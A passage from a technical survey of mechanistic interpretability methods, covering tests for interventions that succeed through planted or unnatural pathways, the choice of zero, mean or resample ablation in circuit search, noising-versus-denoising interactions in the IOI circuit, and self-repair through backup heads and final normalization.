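Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference additions and several versions of DAS. They then recalculated each answer with the planted units switched off. An intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism if it had produced the intended answer and that answer flipped when the units were off.

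They used these labels to evaluate three methods of detecting wrong-mechanism successes. The first measures the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbor. The second records each later MLP neuron's normal range on natural prompts with the same answer, repeats the intervention with every neuron clamped to that range, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The third extends the second by moving each layer's activation towards nearby natural ones before clamping, so that it can also detect unnatural combinations.

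The table shows results for the "he" or "she" task. Each score is the probability that a method rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. Visible pathways are the three versions that can push single neurons out of their normal range.

| Model | Nearest neighbor, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Clamping with correction, in-range pathways |
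|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

With the in-range pathways included, the nearest-neighbor method scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, worse than guessing. Successes that used the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger change. On the "is" or "are" task, the method scored at most 0.62.

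Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 across both tasks when the pathway was visible. These high scores are partly by design, because the test switches off exactly the kind of activity these pathways create. In-range pathways were harder to detect, and no method did so reliably in every model.

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models. They measured the share of successful interventions for which clamping removed more than a typical prompt's whole logit difference. For whole-activation patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

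The exception came from a restricted form of DAS that must avoid the directions in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with one such direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes were suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" or "are" were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on "he" or "she". All the suspicious cases came from patches at the last token. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody can confirm the mechanism without planted units, and later layers can compensate in ways that distort the clamping test.

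The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against visible pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The test can also miss pathways that run through attention or other token positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token.

### Circuits fitted to one replacement value

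Optimization can find hidden pathways that a researcher would rarely activate by chance. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, most of the logit difference came from those pathways in 81–100% of its successes on "he" or "she". In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all successes to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

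A circuit search can exploit its replacement value in the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the circuit search of Gao and colleagues on simple English sentences. It mostly used zeros instead of averages, because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same performance.

The circuits looked interpretable, but several results suggest that they didn't match the original model:

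- In a nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- One attention head in the original model attends strongly to the name. In the circuit it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the components it kept were almost silent on other words.
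- One component responded to men's names in the original model and to women's names in the circuit.
- In a simplified IOI task, the search used only prompts with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model still gave the right answer an average probability of 81%.

Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before later computations, probably contributed. Zeroing most of the model makes the stream smaller, so the final normalization scales up what remains, turning a weak signal for the right answer into a strong one. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalized better in one model but worse in another. The post suggests that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits.

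In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all three replacement values. They made many variants of published circuits by swapping some components or connections for others, and compared variants of equal size. The table shows how often the variant with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers on fewer new prompts than the other variant did.

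| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Giving a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation usually did worst, but on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, mean ablation did worse. Resampling produced errors on every task. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits from four automatic search methods, resampling favored the worse circuit in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. Restoring selected signals from the full model reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they tested. This supports their explanation that a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement values.

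The table is biased towards resampling, though. Geng and colleagues measured agreement with the full model while resampling everything outside the circuit. Unlike the scores for zeros and means, the resampling scores were therefore used to predict performance under the same kind of ablation. Some errors may also occur because the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, while agreement compares only the chosen answers.

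A circuit found with one replacement value should also work with others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds this requirement into the search. Its method splits a model's weight matrices into subcomponents and requires that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. There are too many combinations to test all of them, so the method tests random ones and ones selected by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible.

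A commenter on the LessWrong post recommends a similar test for circuits, in which an adversary chooses which components outside the circuit to ablate. An adversary that tailored its choice to each prompt could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with a proof. Let $f_G(x)$ be the full model's output and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values $\alpha$. They call the circuit patching-robust if, for every reference input $x$,

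$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z}),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains all the values that those components can take on a continuous region of inputs $\mathcal{Z}$. They found circuits with this guarantee in vision models that are standard test cases for verification software. Even these circuits may face unnatural combinations, because $\alpha$ comes from one input while the circuit processes another. The guarantee also doesn't extend to zeros or means unless the components can really take those values on $\mathcal{Z}$.

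### Checking whether an unnatural state explains a conflict

The fact that zero is off-distribution doesn't by itself explain why zero ablation does more damage than mean ablation. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations in OPT-6.7B to zero, which is far outside their normal range, without changing the model's perplexity. In Miller and colleagues' compiled model, zeroing an edge did damage because it removed positional information.

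A more direct check, suggested by Liu and Chen's clamping test, is to repeat the zero ablation while holding later neurons within their normal range on the task's prompts. If most of the extra damage disappears, out-of-range activity was probably responsible. If it remains, the model may be missing a constant it needs, or values that are each normal may form an abnormal combination. The researcher should run the same check under mean and resample ablation, and clamp an unablated run to confirm that clamping alone does little damage.

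The check can make zero ablation alone look responsible for a disagreement when mean ablation also produces an unnatural state. In the two-cluster example, one later neuron outputs 6 under zero ablation, and clamping reduces this to 0. All three later neurons then output 0, as they do under mean ablation, so the two methods agree. But this shared state is unnatural, because either the "singular" or the "plural" neuron is active on every ordinary input. Clamping can't detect this because 0 is within each neuron's normal range.

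## Noising, denoising and interactions between components

Noising and denoising swap the same two activations, but the rest of the network processes the original prompt under noising and the counterfactual prompt under denoising. The two methods can therefore give conflicting results for the same component. If the two effects differ in size, the component's effect must depend on the activations of other components.

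### AND, OR and additive gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the conflict with a small circuit in which a component C combines the outputs of A and B. In the table, 1 is an input's value on the original prompt and 0 its value on the counterfactual prompt. The last column adds a case in which C sums its inputs.

| Experiment | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
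| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an AND gate, noising A breaks the output, but denoising A restores nothing because B still has its counterfactual value. With an OR gate, noising A does nothing because B keeps the gate on, while denoising A restores the output completely. The same is true of B, so noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. With a sum, each input has the same effect in both directions.

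Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual prompts consist of random words, noising detects the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising detects only the neuron.

Researchers often say that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. "Sufficient" is easy to misread as meaning that the component doesn't depend on others. Denoising the neuron works because its activation is copied from the original run, where the neuron needed the head's output to produce it.

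*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports such a conflict on 71 pairs of prompts. The attention sublayer in layer 24 had the largest effect under both noising and denoising, but noising it disrupted the model's behavior much more than denoising it restored that behavior. The paper concludes that this layer is more necessary than sufficient. An AND gate would produce the same pattern if layer 24 were one of several inputs that the model needs together.

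### Sorting connections by gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use such conflicts to classify the edges of a circuit. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare the two:

- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge found by both belongs to an additive gate, which they call an ADDER.

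Most circuit searches use only noising, so they can miss inputs to an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* demonstrates this with a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. The ACDC algorithm recovered only one of the heads. It removes whichever head's edge it tests first, because the other edge keeps the gate on, and it then has to keep the other edge. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient-based searches find neither edge, because they estimate each edge's effect while the other still has its original activation.

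A circuit that includes only one input edge per OR gate can still be faithful, since one input is enough to keep the gate on. But ablating that circuit leaves the other input in place, so the model may still perform the task. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if the model fails without it. They modified three search algorithms to use both noising and denoising and tested them on GPT-2 small. For the same number of edges, ablating the resulting circuits reduced the model's performance more than ablating circuits found by noising alone. The resulting circuits also varied less between random seeds, so some of the instability of published circuits may come from arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges.

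To check the classification on IOI, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, but that result was almost guaranteed because the noising search had already excluded these edges for having little effect.

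They then matched the gates to the head groups that Wang and colleagues had identified. AND gates mostly combined heads from different groups. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly combined heads from the same group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Additive gates, which included the name movers' direct connections to the logits, contributed most to the output.

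The classification requires the two circuits to be similar in size. If the noising search keeps 140 edges and the denoising search keeps 100, at least 40 edges appear only in the noising circuit and count as AND edges, even if every edge in the model is additive. Chen and colleagues call this a misalignment of scale. They compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found that misclassification was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal.

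Using circuits of equal size creates another problem. If two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second, so the method finds equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the model contains. Chen and colleagues report nearly equal numbers of all three kinds for ACDC and attribute this to its greedy search, but for AND and OR edges the matched sizes are enough to explain it. Comparing the sizes of the two effects avoids both this problem and the usual dependence on thresholds.

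### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, make that comparison for any component, whether or not it resembles a gate. Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ the counterfactual prompt and $M$ the component. They measure the model's score $Y$, such as the logit difference, in four runs:

- $Y(a)$, the original run;
- $Y(a')$, the counterfactual run;
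- $Y(a, M(a'))$, the original run with the component's counterfactual activation (noising);
- $Y(a', M(a))$, the counterfactual run with the component's original activation (denoising).

The effect of denoising is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the effect of noising is the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

The difference between them is the interaction (INT):

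$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

For the AND gate, the table above gives PIE = 0, NIE = 1 and INT = 1. For the OR gate, PIE = 1, NIE = 0 and INT = −1. For the sum, PIE = 1, NIE = 1 and INT = 0. Since INT is a difference between two effects on the same pair of prompts, the paired bootstrap described earlier can test whether it differs from zero.

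These terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. Giving this patient aspirin without the drug achieves nothing, but withholding aspirin during treatment removes the whole benefit. Pearl shows that in a linear system the two directions would give the same answer.

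Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the effect of giving the aspirin without the drug. This corresponds to the effect of denoising, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the "pure indirect effect". Two papers can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same component simply because they define the term differently.

Medical researchers have also debated whether interactions are worth studying. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that interactions can reveal how a disease develops. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so in their simplified example it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, which is an interaction. Radiation damage to the gonads, by contrast, causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so its effect is purely indirect.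 Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in neural networks and recommend reporting them instead of trying to eliminate them.

### Why every component can interact with the rest

A component can interact with others even if none of them is specialized to work with it. Later components receive only the sum of its output and everything that bypasses it, including the earlier contents of the residual stream and the outputs of other heads in the same layer. If they respond nonlinearly to that sum, the effect of changing one term depends on the others.

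The toy models of Chen and colleagues show that simple units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that computes $\max(0, A+B-1)$ is an AND gate, and one that computes $1-\max(0, 1-A-B)$ is an OR gate. Both depend only on the sum $A+B$, but the AND gate's output starts rising when the sum reaches 1, whereas the OR gate's output stops rising there.

For the general case, let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

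$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert.$$

Here $\Psi$ is the function that turns the residual stream into the final score, and $\bar H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. The maximum is over the same region. The gap between mean and resample ablation also depends on curvature, but along the directions in which the component itself varies, whereas the interaction depends on how the component and its bypass combine.

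The interaction is zero if the later layers are affine in this region, meaning that the score is a constant plus a linear function of the stream. It is also zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. Attention and layer normalization are nonlinear, so the interaction is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it can be small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

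The interaction therefore depends on the prompts as well as the weights. Suppose both inputs to the unit $\max(0, A+B-1)$ are 1 on the original prompt and 0.5, rather than 0, on the counterfactual prompt. The unit outputs 1 in the original run, 0.5 when one input has its counterfactual value, and 0 when both do. Noising or denoising one input now changes the output by 0.5, so the AND gate is additive on these prompts even though its weights are the same.

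In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, a researcher could similarly replace only "Nobel" with a random word. The bypass still contains "Peace", so denoising the head is now enough to restore "Prize". This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring a model. They note that denoising often misses components and noising often flags many, and that a narrow change reduces both problems.

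Small interactions could also explain an early result in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which studied how language models associate occupations with gender. The researchers took prompts such as "The nurse said that" and replaced "nurse" with "man". The total effect of the replacement was close to the sum of its direct and indirect effects, which they found surprising for a nonlinear model. This is consistent with the equation above if changing one word moves the activations only a little, or if the later layers happen to be nearly affine between the two prompts.

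### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all four runs for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, using 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. For head 9.9, a name mover, the formula gives

$$\text{NIE} = 2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294.$$

Putting the head's original activation into the ABC run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, but putting its ABC activation into the original run (noising) lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranks first under denoising and 12th under noising. Chen and colleagues classified the name movers' direct connections to the logits as additive. This is compatible with the asymmetry because patching a whole head also changes what later heads receive, and those heads may partly offset the change.

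The results for another name mover, head 9.6, conflict in sign. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 1.085, but noising it also raised the logit difference, by 0.473. Ranked by signed effect, it is second under denoising and 142nd under noising. Ranked by absolute effect, it would be ninth under noising, but would appear to harm the task.

The table gives the range of average effects in each group of heads. Positive values mean that the original activation helps the model choose the right name.

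| Head group | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.821 to 2.575 | −2.281 to −0.443 | −0.473 to 0.378 |
| Backup name movers | −0.361 to 0.481 | −0.368 to 0.181 | −0.359 to 0.336 |
| S-inhibition heads | −0.021 to 0.254 | 0.378 to 1.236 | 0.505 to 1.214 |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | −0.142 to 0.020 | 0.067 to 1.062 | 0.059 to 1.082 |
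| Negative name movers | −1.614 to −0.849 | 0.021 to 0.365 | −1.249 to −0.828 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Name movers, and the backup name movers that behave like them, have a negative interaction, meaning they contribute less when the rest of the model is also processing the original prompt. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads contribute almost nothing under denoising and get nearly all their noising effect from the interaction. S-inhibition heads mostly follow this second pattern. The two negative name movers lower the score under both noising and denoising, but less under noising.

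The experiment's design explains much of the second pattern. These heads help the name movers attend to the right name. In the ABC run, the prompt contains other names, such as "Gary" and "Nora", so a name mover can't copy "Mary" no matter where it attends. Restoring an induction head's output therefore does little to increase the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Restoring a name mover's output does increase it, because that output already contains "Mary".

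Each ranking therefore misses different parts of the circuit. Suppose a researcher keeps the 26 highest-ranked heads, the number in the published circuit. The noising ranking would include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the denoising ranking would include only one of them, head 5.5. The four backup heads that resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. Three of the four are still in the top 26, so the more serious omission under noising at this circuit size is name mover 9.6.

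The denoising effect also varied widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

### When the counterfactual prompts differ

Noising and denoising don't always produce such different rankings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement and 0.919 for IOI when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names. With ABC prompts, the correlation for IOI fell to 0.509. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model, correlations were as low as 0.15.

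The high correlation for swapped names can occur even if the heads interact strongly. Suppose one prompt's answer is "Mary" and another's is "John". If the "Mary" prompt is the original, noising puts an activation from the "John" prompt into the "Mary" run and measures how far the score moves from "Mary" towards "John". If the "John" prompt is the original, denoising performs the same patch and measures the same movement. So when a dataset contains each pair equally often in both orders, the average noising and denoising effects must be equal, however strongly the heads interact on individual pairs.

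Randomly drawn IOI prompts should come close to this balance, and agreement prompts may too if they switch between singular and plural. The remaining differences in rank could come from sampling error among the many heads with tiny effects. ABC prompts break the symmetry because they have no right answer. A researcher can check whether interactions are weak or cancel out by measuring their size on individual pairs, for example with the average of $\text{INT}^2$.

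Two experiments that patch in the same direction can also conflict because their counterfactual prompts differ. Induction head 5.5 has the second-largest positive effect of all 144 heads under noising with ABC prompts, but all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 under noising with swapped names. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so patching from it can't detect a component that signals only that some name has repeated.

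Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change an IOI prompt and what each change shows. Their example prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table gives the three names in order.

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John, Mary, Mary | The identity and position of the right answer |
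| Mary, John, Mary | The identity of the right answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name has repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

In the third row, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but is still the second name in the sentence. A component that records only "the answer is the second name" has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. In the second row, the right answer becomes the first name, and patching the same component can change the result. The two experiments test for different information, so they can give different results for this component and both be correct.

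The same choice comes up with multiple-choice questions, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies using two kinds of counterfactual prompt. One changes the letter or symbol of the right option, and the other changes its content. A component that selects the right content and one that links this content to a letter can respond differently to the two changes, so a researcher who used only one kind of prompt could easily miss part of the process.

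### Limits of the interaction term

The sign of a head's interaction doesn't identify its relationship with other heads. The early heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, for example. To distinguish them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise two components at once and compare the result with their separate effects:

$$\text{NIE}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B).$$

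The cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in one component's noising effect when the other is already ablated. Its sign is easy to confuse with that of INT. For an AND gate, ablating either input or both has an effect of 1, so xINT is −1, while INT is +1. For an OR gate, xINT is +1 and INT is −1.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions. Each head mattered less once the other was ablated, as expected of heads in a chain. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions, even though the negative name movers also depend on S-inhibition heads. Ablating head 8.6 halved the effects of the two negative name movers, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. The cross-interactions are positive because the effects that shrink are harmful. A researcher therefore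 needs to know the sign of the original effects before interpreting a positive cross-interaction as redundancy.

A negative INT is also ambiguous, since three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had almost the same effect after the name movers were removed. A single head's INT measures its combined interaction with everything else in the model, and only further experiments can show which components are responsible.

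Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their results partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do by ablating them in groups. A researcher studying a new model would have the interaction values but wouldn't know what the components do. If the same components share several functions, each interaction may also be a mixture of different relationships. Researchers can use the interactions to choose which groups of components to test together, but they still need to run those tests.

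Mean ablation doesn't allow the same decomposition. A researcher can put a head's average activation into the original run, but denoising starts from a counterfactual run, and no prompt makes every component output its average. PIE and INT are therefore undefined. The same is true of zero ablation, unless some prompt makes the components output zeros.

Cross-interactions can still be measured with mean ablation because they need only the original run and runs with one or both components ablated. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses mean ablation to study ten IOI heads. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads were mostly redundant, while heads from the two earliest groups in the circuit mostly worked in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found redundancy on IOI. Ablating the name movers and their backups together lowered the score by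 1.30, while their separate effects added up to only 0.67.

To test whether such results depend on the replacement value, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used both mean and resample ablation on GPT-2 small's early MLPs in the later-year task. Under mean ablation, removing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, was 0.216, compared with 0.194 under resample ablation. The interaction had the same sign under both methods for all six pairs of MLPs tested, so the way the components combine here was not an artefact of one replacement value.

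Interactions between groups of heads also affect faithfulness scores. On IOI, replacing the activations of the 118 heads outside the published circuit with activations from ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit's 26 heads already had ABC activations, the same replacement raised the logit difference by 1.08. The outside heads therefore favor the correct name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is ablated. A faithfulness test measures only the first effect, because it always leaves the circuit intact.

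## Compensation and backup components

Ablating a component sometimes changes later components' outputs in ways that make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair. A component that contributes a lot to the right answer can then look unimportant under ablation.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any later component. After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by a normalization factor and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. If that factor stays constant, the logit is a sum with one term per component:

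$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_i w \cdot c_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is component $i$'s output, $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct token's logit, and $b$ is a constant. The direct effect of component $i$ is $w \cdot c_i$. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates it and lets the later components recompute their outputs.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's own direct effect:

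$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. An activation from an unrelated prompt usually has a direct effect near zero, so resampling changes the direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has offset 60% of the loss.

Measured self-repair is the net change in later components' contributions to the logit after a head is ablated. Ablation can also remove information that later components depend on, which lowers the logit further. If some components' contributions fall by 0.3 in this way while others rise by 0.3, measured self-repair is zero even though some components compensated for the ablated head.

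### Backup name movers

Self-repair was first observed in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues found the three name movers with path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on an ABC prompt while holding the other heads at their original outputs. They then mean-ablated all three at once to check for more copies of these heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" repeated its path patching after ablating the name mover heads and found that heads with small effects before were now the main contributors. It labeled eight of these backup name movers, choosing those that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, a choice it calls arbitrary. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and write much as name movers do, while the other four attend to both names equally or mainly to "John", the repeated name. Both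 negative name movers also became less harmful, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which encourages redundancy, was responsible.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated whole attention and MLP layers by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

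In "The Hydra Effect," McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

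Late MLP layers also contributed to the compensation. These layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that promotes the token is missing, they lower the logit less. When early layers were ablated, most of the response came from later attention layers, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs. At that layer, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

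This shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still strengthen self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make backups useful even without dropout.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what negative name mover 10.7 does outside the IOI task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Ablating everything the head does except this suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

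Copy suppression causes self-repair without any backup components. In the IOI task, the two negative name movers suppress "Mary", the correct answer, less once the name movers no longer predict it. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct effect before and after ablating name movers, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads.

Backup heads attend less to a name when name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are missing. But most of them hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". The signal that suppresses the backup heads must therefore lie mostly in a different, unidentified part of that output.

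McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to encode tokens and to compute logits, while Pythia uses two.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Self-repair also occurs outside narrow tasks such as IOI and factual recall. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects, a sign of self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the same head could remove almost all of its contribution on one token and almost none on another, and on some tokens the correct token's logit rose.

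Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to single MLP neurons that perform erasure. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In one experiment on Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most in the last layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of tokens. They picked this neuron separately for each token from 11,008 candidates, so the figure partly reflects selection. Many other neurons changed by small amounts that partly cancelled, so the top neurons' shares can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

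Self-repair occurred even after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLPs run in parallel in this model, so no later component could have compensated, leaving the final normalization as the remaining explanation.

### How the final normalization causes self-repair

The normalization factor is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Let $S$ be the factor in the original run and $S'$ the factor after the ablation. For a head with no later components, Rushing and Nanda derive

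$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is above 1 and the model scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, so removing the head leaves 9.5 before rescaling. A ratio of 1.02 brings the logit to 9.69, a net fall of 0.31. A ratio of 1.06 brings it to 10.07, so ablating a helpful head raises the logit.

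The replacement value determines how much the length changes. Suppose the rest of the stream is (10, 0), and the head outputs (0.6, 0.8) on half of all prompts, including the current one, and (0.6, −0.8) on the other half.

| Replacement | Length of the stream | $S/S'$ | Gain on a logit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 10.00 | 1.063 | 0.63 |
| Mean, (0.6, 0) | 10.60 | 1.003 | 0.03 |
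| The other natural output | 10.63 | 1 | 0 |

The other natural output preserves the length because it matches the original both in size and in how much it points along the rest of the stream. An output of the same size at right angles to the rest, (0, 1), would give a ratio of 1.058, almost as high as the ratio under zero ablation.

This may be why resampling also shortens the stream in practice, since an activation from an unrelated prompt is less likely to align with the current one. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing a last-layer head in the same model could raise the correct token's logit even where the head's direct effect was positive. Zero ablation can therefore give the opposite sign from other methods without any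 change in what later components compute. But zeros don't always have an extreme effect, since all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small.

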